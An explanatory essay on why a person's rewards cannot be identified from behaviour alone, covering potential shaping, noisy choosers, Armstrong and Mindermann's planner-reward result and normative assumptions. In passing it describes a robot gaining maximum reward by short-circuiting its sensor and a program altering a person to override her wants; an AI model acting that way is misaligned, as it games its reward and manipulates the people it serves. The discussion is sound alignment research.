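Suppose Nadia's firm has two canteens, A and B, on opposite banks of a river. Each day she either stays where she is or crosses the bridge. The food is equally good on both sides and crossing is a nuisance, so her reward is 0 for staying and −1 for crossing. Her discount factor is 0.9.

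Now give each state s any number Φ(s), known as its *potential*, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Over a whole future s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The total therefore depends only on the starting state, which Nadia can't change. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the same policy remains best.

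With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, the rewards change as follows.

| Move | Added term | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | −1 | 8 |
| B to B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −1 | −11 |

Later losses cancel the bonus Nadia now gets for crossing to B. If she stays at B forever, she loses 1 every day starting the next day, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If she returns the next day, she loses 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under both reward functions, her best policy is never to cross.

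Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward preserves the optimal policies, and that no other added term is guaranteed to do so unless we know more about the environment.

The shaped reward can still do damage if the learner stores it by state and action alone, as "crossing from A is worth 8". Suppose a flood closes the bridge, and anyone who tries to cross ends up back where they started. According to the stored reward, setting out from A now earns 8 every day, with no days at B to cancel it, for a discounted total of 80. The program therefore sends Nadia to the closed bridge every day, and her real total is −10. The program could not have detected the problem from her earlier behaviour, because the shaped reward fit that behaviour perfectly.

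Storing a separate reward for each possible outcome of a move doesn't solve the problem. A failed crossing would then have its own reward, but no crossing failed before the flood, so Nadia's log contains no information about that reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If rewards can depend on the next state, behaviour in the old environment puts essentially no constraint on the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The expected reward is an average of the outcomes' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Old behaviour constrains only the average with the old weights, and the individual rewards can always be adjusted to give any other average with the new weights without changing the old average.

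### What a noisy chooser reveals

If Nadia is perfectly rational, she never crosses, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether she dislikes crossing slightly or intensely. We can infer this from how often she crosses if her choices are noisy.

In the standard model, the chooser maximises the discounted sum of her rewards plus λ times the entropy of her choices, which measures how evenly she spreads her probabilities. The solution is a form of Boltzmann-rationality in which she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 1 for crossing, Nadia stays on 73% of days and crosses on 27%.

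Econometricians derived the same formula from different assumptions, in a field called *dynamic discrete choice*. They assume people choose perfectly, but each option carries a small random reward, for example from a passing mood, which the chooser knows and the observer doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these random rewards follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the two models predict the same behaviour.

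The two models can have opposite implications for a program that chooses on Nadia's behalf. Suppose the program decides that she should never cross. If her crossings were lapses, she gains 0.27 a day, or a discounted total of 2.7. If she crossed only when she was in the mood for it, she loses the total value of her own choices, 3.1, because always staying, whatever her mood, is worth 0. The program cannot determine which model is true from any record of her crossings.

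Even if the learner knows the model and λ, it can't fully determine the reward. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues stated it for entropy-regularised choosers. The reward functions that produce a given policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a],

where v can assign any number to each state, and E[v(s′) | s, a] is its average over the states that may come next. For each choice of v there is one such reward function, and v is then the chooser's value function. Any two of these reward functions differ by potential shaping.

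We can check the amount of freedom by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers in total, and n unknowns remain. The two canteens have four unknown rewards, and Nadia's behaviour supplies two numbers. Her behaviour still rules out more rewards than it would if she were perfectly rational. A constant reward, for example, no longer fits, because she would then cross over on half of all days. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, with a further exception for situations that never arise.

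The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward for each action λ times the logarithm of its probability. Nadia then gets a higher reward for the actions she takes more often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward function of the form above, including this one, gives the right difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. This reward function is therefore enough for a program that only has to compare plans for the same two canteens with the same open bridge.

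### A second environment

Neither more computation nor ten more years of the same log can narrow the set of compatible rewards any further, since they all give the same probability to every log Nadia could produce in her current environment. Observing her choices in a different environment can narrow it a great deal.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisy choosers have the same reward function and their environments are "value-distinguishing", their policies determine that function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward in both.

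In the two-canteen example, also observing Nadia in a period when her discount factor is 0.5 is enough to expose the altered rewards in the table. For the alteration to go unnoticed, the added terms would have to be shaping terms for 0.5 as well. Staying at A adds 0, so the new potential of A must be 0. Staying at B adds −1, so the new potential of B must be 2. Crossing from A to B should then add 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the table has 9.

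Observing Nadia while the bridge is closed also distinguishes the two rewards. Both actions now leave her on the same bank, so only their immediate rewards can affect her choice. She sets out from A on 27% of days with her true reward, but would do so on more than 99.9% with the shaped reward. The program can get the evidence it needs from the same flood that would have misled it, provided it observes Nadia before it starts giving orders.

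Observing choices under some changes of environment still leaves part of the reward unidentified. Suppose the state includes the day of the week, and Nadia enjoys lunch more on Fridays, whatever she eats. Nothing she orders can make Friday come sooner, so the extra enjoyment never affects her choices, even if the menu or the discount factor changes.

Other changes identify the reward in theory but hardly in practice. If the bridge reopens but crossings fail 1% of the time, the environment is value-distinguishing, but its signal about how much Nadia prefers one bank to the other is a hundred times weaker than the signal from the closed bridge. An error of 0.01 in a measured log-probability can then change the inferred difference in value between the banks by more than 1, which is the size of the penalty for crossing. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their result depends mainly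 on avoiding this kind of near-degeneracy.

A known end date can replace the second environment if the reward function stays the same over time. Suppose we can observe many customers like Nadia in their last week at the firm. Their choices on the final day depend only on that day's rewards, while their choices the day before also depend on which bank they would rather be on for the final day. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing choices across days in this way determines the reward up to a constant if the chooser can reach every state and has sufficiently varied routes. Two days are enough in the two-canteen example.

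For perfectly rational choosers, two environments are generally too few, because each choice reveals only which action is better. Amin and Singh show how a learner could find the rewards if it could design environments at will. It first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. In each environment, it pairs up the states and lets the agent either remain in its state for ever or switch to the other one, which reveals the better of each pair. It then measures every other state against gambles between the best and worst, much as in the lasagne procedure. With 100 states, about 21 environments determine every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

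Nobody has such power over a person's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

A learner may not need the exact reward to act well in a new environment. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that behaviour in several environments can guarantee successful transfer without fully identifying the reward, if the transition matrices are linearly independent.

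All these results assume that the learner knows which options the chooser had. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare duties or a lack of accessible transport. Observing someone with childcare duties in several cities won't help if the learner overlooks those duties in every city.

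### What each kind of evidence leaves open

We can also ask Nadia to compare possible futures instead of watching what she does. Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, would leave undetermined in a single known environment. A "history" is a complete sequence of states and actions from a possible starting point, and a "fragment" is any finite stretch of one. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula with a known consistency parameter.

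| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choice probabilities of a noisy chooser | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep its average |
| Noisy comparisons of histories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
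| Error-free choices between gambles over histories | The same, and the unit |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the unit and rewards for impossible moves, and in some environments much more |

Comparisons of fragments are so informative because they can isolate a single day. With her true reward, Nadia prefers a day of staying at A, worth 0, to a day of crossing to B, worth −1. With the shaped reward, she would prefer crossing, worth 8, to staying, still worth 0, because the later losses that offset the bonus aren't part of the fragment. But the comparison distinguishes the two rewards only if she judges the day without considering where it leaves her, which people may find hard.

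Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, for the same reason that noisy behaviour reveals more than perfect behaviour. If Nadia always picks the better fragment, we learn only how she ranks the two, but if she picks it 73% of the time, we also learn how much she prefers it. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and other kinds of error may not provide the same information.

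By the paper's test, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that fit the data would lead to the same result. If the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment, almost every source in the table passes. Error-free comparisons are the exception because, as with Nadia's dishes, knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough to rank gambles. Far fewer sources pass if the program must act in a different environment.

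Combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. However, most sources leave similar things open within the same environment, so Skalse and colleagues consider data from several environments more promising.

The test also applies when several agents respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find a reward that preserves the agents' strategic behaviour, not necessarily the exact reward. It shows that a single fixed pair of policies can be too little evidence even for this.

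### Choosing among the rewards that fit

If no further evidence is available, the learner can add an assumption. Econometricians usually pick an *anchor action* in each state and assume its reward is known. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Magnac and Thesmar proved that an anchor determines all the other rewards.

Suppose the program assumes that staying is worth 0 on both banks. In Kang's version of the proof, the value V of being on either bank satisfies −log(0.73) + 0.9V = V, so V is about 3.13. The reward for crossing is then log(0.27) + V − 0.9V, or −1, which is correct.

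But if a day of staying at B is really worth 1 to Nadia, the same assumption leads to the same distortion as in the shaping table. The program has to subtract 1 from staying at B to make it worth 0. It must then add 9 to crossing to B and subtract 10 from crossing back to keep her behaviour the same. When the flood comes, the program will send her to the closed bridge. An anchor is compatible with any noisy policy, so no behaviour at the two canteens could have shown that the assumption was wrong.

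*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor to a known average reward in each state. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply that average. This is safer than setting an action's reward to 0 for convenience, because the average comes from measured outcomes.

Behaviour can at least refute other assumptions. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, can recover a reward that depends only on the state. Kang shows that the method also needs actions whose outcomes are certain, suitably connected states and training that reaches an exact optimum. Nadia's behaviour rules out a reward that depends only on which bank she is on. With such a reward, she would tend to stay on the better bank and leave the worse one, but she stays put on 73%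 of days at each bank.

A more cautious approach is to keep all the compatible rewards and choose the output whose largest possible error across them is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, likes or dislikes various objects on a three-lane road, and the learner must estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the compatible rewards gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, while the true answer was 0.39. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, but an answer based on an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

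The method also shows how much uncertainty remains. Alice's range includes 0, so the feedback did not even establish which way of steering she preferred. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error may be incompatible with the evidence. If a reward could only be 0 or 1, for example, that estimate would be 0.5, which is certainly wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without a bound of this kind, their method couldn't help the program at the closed bridge. The potential of B could be any number, positive or negative, so setting out from A could be arbitrarily good or bad, and the worst case would have no limit whatever the program did. The program would learn more from watching for one morning whether Nadia sets out than from any rule for choosing among the rewards that fit her old behaviour.

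## What choices leave open when the chooser's rationality is unknown

The program can learn what Nadia wants from a morning of watching her at the closed bridge only if it knows how her wants lead to her actions. The results so far assume that it does, with Nadia either always picking the best action or erring at random in a known way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls such an assumption a "behavioural model", a function that turns each reward function into a policy. This is the same thing as a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer if it has to work out the planner as well as the reward function.

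Suppose Nadia tells a colleague that she wants to eat less sugar, but every week she takes the canteen's chocolate cake instead of the apples next to it. Most people would conclude that she wants to cut down on sugar but gives in to temptation. A program inferring her preferences has only her remark and her choices as evidence, and many other explanations fit that evidence equally well.

### Five explanations of a slice of cake

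Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p and call a pair (p, R) *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The policy covers everything Nadia does, so a compatible pair has to produce both her remark and her choice of dessert, as all five pairs in the table do.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a program serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Outputs Nadia's actual policy, whatever the reward | Anything, since nothing matters |
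| Greedy | 1 for whatever Nadia would do in that situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Make sure she keeps talking about sugar and taking cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Nadia would do, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Prevent whatever she would have done |
| Acceptable | Mostly health, with a little for the taste of cake | Pursues the reward, but overrates food that is in sight | Move the cake out of sight |
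| Acceptable, negated | The same numbers with the signs reversed | Does with each reward function what the acceptable planner would do with its opposite | Serve as much sugar as possible |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are *degenerate*. Anyone can write them down for any policy without learning anything about the person. A program that used the anti-greedy pair would keep Nadia away from the cake, which happens to be what she asked for, but it would also keep her away from curry on the days she would have ordered it.

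The negated pair produces the same policy because its two minus signs cancel. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that outputs for R what p outputs for −R. So −p applied to −R outputs p(R), which is Nadia's policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line, because a planner that outputs π for every reward function meets this condition. So Nadia's behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

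Suppose Nadia can take cake or an apple, and only three reward functions are possible: she prefers cake, she prefers the apple, or she doesn't care. A planner assigns one of the two actions to each reward function, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward function. Nadia takes the cake. For each reward function, four of the eight planners output "cake", so if all planners were equally likely beforehand, the three reward functions are as probable as they were before she chose. Restricting the planners makes her choice informative. If we keep only the two planners that always follow a strict preference, and the reward functions were equally likely at first, the odds become 2 : 1 : 0 for preferring cake, not caring and preferring the apple.

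This example is easy to compute, since it has only 24 pairs to list. In the general case, Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, so it has nothing left to observe. Faster computation wouldn't help it, and neither would an oracle for the halting problem, so the limit is one of identification rather than computation.

### At least half of the worst possible loss

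A program that can't identify Nadia's reward function might look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function she could have. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no such policy exists, using a theorem from a different problem.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the total reward the best policy would have earned minus the total the agent earns. If the signal can be wrong in any way, every hypothesis about the true reward has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the error is reversed to match, so the agent sees the same readings.

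Suppose the program chooses 20 desserts for Nadia. Under one hypothesis, an apple is worth 1 and cake 0. Under the other, cake is worth 1 and an apple 0. If the program orders k apples, its regret is 20 − k under the first hypothesis and k under the second. Whatever k is, one of these is at least 10, which is half the worst possible regret of 20.

The general proof works the same way. Take the reward function with the widest gap between the highest total M and the lowest total m that any policy can earn. An agent that earns G has a regret of M − G under this reward function and G − m under its mirror image. The two add up to M − m, which is the worst possible regret, so at least one of them is half of it or more. For every policy π, then,

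max(R) Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max(π′, R) Reg(π′, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty signal with Nadia's behaviour and the fault with her planner. A reviewer of their paper for the NeurIPS 2018 conference considered this a small step and advised them to put more weight on their results about simplicity.

The bound also applies to a program that imitates Nadia or does nothing. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how likely the bad reward function is. A bound of this kind can hold even when the candidates don't include every possible reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two candidates, each rewarding a different state. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, no policy does better in the worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half the attainable value under either candidate.

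All the positive results of Everitt and colleagues require the signal to be reliable in certain known states and wrong in at most q of the others. For Nadia, this would mean assuming that she makes no mistakes about, say, soup, and is wrong about at most three other dishes. Everitt and colleagues also prove that, even under strong simplifying assumptions, agents that use Bayes' rule to reason about the possible errors can have nearly the maximum regret.

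### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever infinitely many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A learner could do the same with planners and reward functions. In Bayesian terms, the probability of Nadia's policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p.

The probability of a reward function given the observed choices is undefined without a prior P(p) over planners. A natural choice is to give more weight to planners with shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this weighting does not rule out the degenerate planner-reward pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and assume the learner knows it exactly, although no program can compute it.

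The degenerate pairs look wasteful, because each contains Nadia's whole policy. But every compatible pair contains her whole policy, since one can recover it by running the planner on the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations that a sensible programming language should be able to express briefly:

- attach the zero reward function to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
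- run a planner on a reward function to get a policy
- negate both members of a pair
- turn a policy into the planner that always outputs it
- turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it

Short chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. For instance, to get the indifferent pair, we run the planner on the reward function, turn the resulting policy into a planner that always outputs that policy, and pair this planner with the zero reward function. A language is *c-reasonable* if applying any of these chains, or the negation alone, adds at most c bits to the length of a pair's shortest description.

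Suppose the simplest pair compatible with Nadia's policy takes a billion bits to describe, in a language with c = 100. Applying the chain for the indifferent pair gives a description of at most a billion and one hundred bits. The indifferent pair can't take fewer than a billion bits, because it is also compatible with her policy, so it is within c bits of the minimum. The same argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. By the same definition, negating the acceptable pair raises or lowers its complexity by at most c bits.

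The two propositions, both proved, guarantee only that the degenerate pairs are never much more complex than the simplest pair. A difference of a hundred bits is negligible in a description of a billion bits, but a learner that weights programs as Solomonoff induction does would favour the shorter description by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If the acceptable pair were the simplest, such a learner could still be almost certain of it.

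The negated pair is harder to rule out, because the extra program length it needs could be close to zero. A programming language may let us write Nadia's goals as rewards she seeks or as penalties she avoids, with equally short programs for both. If a learner gives equal weight to a pair and its negation, and to nothing else, the two reward functions cancel and every plan has an expected value of zero. If one program is slightly shorter, the learner favours that pair, but which program is shorter depends on the language.

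The degenerate pairs differ in how much they harm a learner that, like Dewey's, averages over explanations. The indifferent pair does no harm because it ranks all plans equally, so the remaining explanations determine the decision. The greedy pair biases the program towards doing whatever Nadia would have done, including the liver on the 12th.

### The part that is only a conjecture

Occam's razor leads to the wrong explanation only if the acceptable pair is also noticeably more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

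Their first argument is that an acceptable explanation contains a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation of a person's behaviour has to include how strong this effect is in each situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can use an acceptable pair to calculate how far the person falls short of the best policy in every state. This calculation is trivial for a degenerate pair, because the shortfall is either always zero or the same at every step.

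The second argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An acceptable explanation of Nadia's behaviour therefore includes information about the person judging it, which her policy does not contain.

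Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that derives preferences from behaviour, but have not found one.

Critics have objected that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. An explanation with no initial conditions and a law that this exact history happens fits just as well, and it is barely longer than the shortest description of the history, because it can contain that description. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless for finding laws of nature.

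The comparison shows a gap in the first two arguments, because an explanation can be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate a policy. If Nadia's behaviour comes from a concern for her health and a weakness for cake she can see, the shortest program for her policy may contain both. The indifferent pair would then be that program plus some extra code.

Defenders of the conjecture can reply that physicists mainly want predictions, which any pair that generates the right history will provide. But the canteen's program has to separate the reward function from the planner, because it is supposed to serve the reward function and correct for the planner. The acceptable pair also has to generate both the policy and the size of Nadia's error in every situation. The program for this pair must be longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, unless some simple procedure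 derives the errors from the policy.

This makes the conjecture plausible, but it is hard to test because nobody can compute the complexities involved. Even if the conjecture is false, the shortest program for a human policy might have thousands of interacting parts, with nothing to mark which are wants and which are flaws.

The published paper also leaves the size of c open. It calls a language reasonable if it has a c that "we feel is intuitively low enough". In the submitted version, a theorem made an assumption about the complexity of the acceptable pair. The NeurIPS reviewer who knew the work on corrupted rewards called this assumption strong and asked for an upper bound on the constant, since a large constant would make the results much weaker. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found their case for the assumption convincing.

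Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal conclusion is false in some languages. A language could use the symbol 0 for the acceptable pair and give every other pair a very long description. Occam's razor would then select the acceptable pair, but only because the language's designer already knew which one it was. As with AIXI's prior, there is no agreed criterion for which languages are reasonable.

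### Charging for time as well as length

Degenerate pairs may look simple only because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to check every option by simulating Nadia to see whether she would choose it. With 12 dishes, that takes 12 simulations per lunch.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that include running time. One adds the logarithm of the time to the length of the programs, so running 12 simulations instead of one adds fewer than four bits. The other adds the time itself, which could be a serious penalty. But the indifferent planner's running time adds little under either measure, because it ignores its reward function and takes hardly longer than the policy alone. The greedy planner can be just as fast if it can read the reward function's source code. It can then detect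 the instruction "give 1 for whatever Nadia would do", simulate her once and output the result. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has a trivial member. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, on odd dates Nadia might follow her fixed policy regardless of reward, and on even dates she might greedily maximize a reward for following it.

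### More canteens and more customers

Observing Nadia in a second environment removed a lot of ambiguity when her planner was known. It may not help when her planner is unknown, because a candidate planner can output her actual policy for each new environment.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore consider the assumption that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. They note that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks. The assumption also doesn't exclude the negated pair, because the two minus signs cancel in every environment.

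Observing more people has a similar effect. Suppose all the canteen's customers share one planner and differ only in their reward functions. If Nadia takes cake and Omar takes an apple in the same situation, the indifferent explanation fails, because a planner that ignores the reward function can't give them different policies. But the greedy planner still fits both, if Nadia's reward function favours what she does and Omar's favours what he does. We can also still negate the shared planner and everyone's reward function at once, and observing more customers doesn't reduce this ambiguity.

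Economists face a related problem even when they assume that people are rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys models that contain a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions will do, and her discount factor. Choices alone cannot identify all three. Nadia may take the cake because she wants sugar, because she wrongly believes it is sugar-free, or because she gives little weight to next year's health. Economists add further assumptions to separate these explanations, but a model with a false assumption can still fit her behaviour perfectly.

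### Assuming that people are fairly competent

One remedy is to assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the anti-greedy planner and, for anyone who is more competent than not, the negated pair. Shah and colleagues tested how much difference the assumption makes.

Shah and colleagues simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping or gave in to nearby rewards. Each type also had a version with random noise. A neural network had to learn the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 demonstrations by one type of agent. They then worked out the best plan for the learned rewards and measured what share of the highest possible true reward it earned.

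When the network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, and so started from an assumption of competence, the rewards it learned earned 86% of the maximum on average. Without this initial training, they earned about 3%. Yet the network without it was better at predicting behaviour when the walls of the grid moved, correctly predicting 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the other network. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted.

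In another version of the method, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 tasks. It learned the planner from these and used it to infer the rewards in the remaining 1,000. Acting on the inferred rewards earned about 90% of the maximum. An experimenter can look up the true rewards of a simulated agent, but to use this method on Nadia, someone would have to decide in which situations her wants are already known.

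Assuming that people are competent also has a drawback, because the greedy pair satisfies that assumption perfectly. If Nadia's reward function gives 1 for whatever she does, she never makes a mistake. The more weight a learner gives to competence, the more it will interpret her lapses as things she wanted to do, and the more likely it is to infer that she wanted the cake and also wanted to say that she didn't.

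One commenter on a post by Armstrong about the same result suggests looking for a simple reward function that the person pursues effectively, but adds that this tends to pick out means instead of ends. Nadia is quite good at earning money, and "she wants money" is a simple theory, so this method might settle on it even if money is only a means for her. Another commenter points out that competence needs a standard of comparison. If people's actions happen to make some catastrophe more likely than random actions would, a learner that assumes they are better than random at pursuing their goals might conclude that they want the catastrophe.

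A third commenter argues that everyday observations exclude most of the dangerous candidate reward functions. For example, people who pick up a kitchen knife generally make a sandwich and don't stab themselves. Armstrong agrees that a few obvious constraints exclude many reward functions, but doubts that they leave only safe ones. In his view, a designer who kept adding constraints until only the right reward function remained would in effect have written it by hand. They disagree about how many constraints are enough, and neither has proved an answer.

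### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive how things ought to be solely from how they are.

One such assumption is that what Nadia says she wants when no food is in front of her is evidence of what she wants. It would settle the cake case in favour of the acceptable explanation. Without it, her remark is just another piece of behaviour that all five pairs in the table predict. People also say things to be polite, to impress others or because they misjudge themselves, so the assumption needs exceptions, which are also normative.

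Another appendix to the paper illustrates a different kind of assumption with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, which would give him four of a kind. This is very unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

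Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read the program could tell which Alice was playing, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. In practice we might watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but they note that we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

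People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Nadia's colleagues all give the same account of the cake, and Nadia would probably accept it. This may seem puzzling if observation can't reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A common evolutionary origin would explain these shared assumptions. If people use similar mental machinery to interpret both others and themselves, their judgements will tend to agree.

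This answer explains the agreement but does not show that the shared assumptions are correct. One could respond that there is no higher standard, and that what Nadia wants is just whatever she and other people would recognise as her wants. On that view, a learner must learn to interpret behaviour as people do, which it can do only if its designers tell it that human interpretations are the ones that count. People's intuitions are also most reliable in familiar situations, and they may give no clear answer about someone whose mind a machine has altered.

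Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. The switch may override the agent's wish to press the first button, free the agent to press the second as it wanted to, or change which button it enjoys. All three explanations fit the agent's behavior, even though we know its complete algorithm. This ambiguity matters because a powerful program could change the person as well as the person's options.

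If hypnosis made Nadia crave plain rice, her behaviour would fit a pair in which she had always valued rice under hypnosis and was perfectly rational. It would also fit a pair in which she still wanted curry and the hypnosis had damaged her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest describing a program as *overriding* someone's reward function if it brings about a situation in which her behaviour serves that function badly. But even a program that knew her true reward function would have a reason to interfere if she were not fully rational, because it could increase her reward by turning her into a perfect maximiser. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework cannot represent a person's interest in making her own decisions.

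### The easy problem and the philosophers' version

Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is an informal version of the same problem, in which the machine has a complete lookup table of what a person would do in any situation. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair", because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour a machine should discard when it tries to do better than the person. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model by making predictions more accurate. He expects describing human imperfections to be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

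Christiano is more optimistic about narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, it is roughly true that she wants to arrive and makes small random errors, so a program that assumes this will do well. He doubts that such a simple model would work for designing a city or running a company. His view is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a solution has to include assumptions that go beyond behaviour. Christiano asks whether anyone can write down good assumptions. He thinks progress in cognitive science might answer that question, but is more likely to show that it was never well defined.

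Philosophers have worked on a broader version of this problem since the 1970s under the name *radical interpretation*. In David Lewis's formulation, we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson treated the problem mainly as one about language. His interpreter assumes that a speaker is largely rational and has largely true beliefs, which is a form of the *principle of charity*. Under Lewis's version of the principle, we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have in his place. Lewis also has a further principle, that we should choose beliefs and desires that make Karl's actions rational.

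In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these principles are normative assumptions, but the philosophers treat them as part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If the philosophers are right, the negated pair is no longer a rival hypothesis about Nadia, because someone who reliably and skillfully brings about the opposite of a goal in every situation doesn't have that goal. This is probably the best reason for ignoring negated pairs, and it doesn't depend on program length.

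The cake is harder to interpret because Lewis's principles support different conclusions. Charity suggests that Nadia cares about her health, as most of us would in her place, while the demand for rational action suggests that she wanted the cake. An interpreter has to decide how much irrationality to accept in order to attribute more familiar desires to her, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

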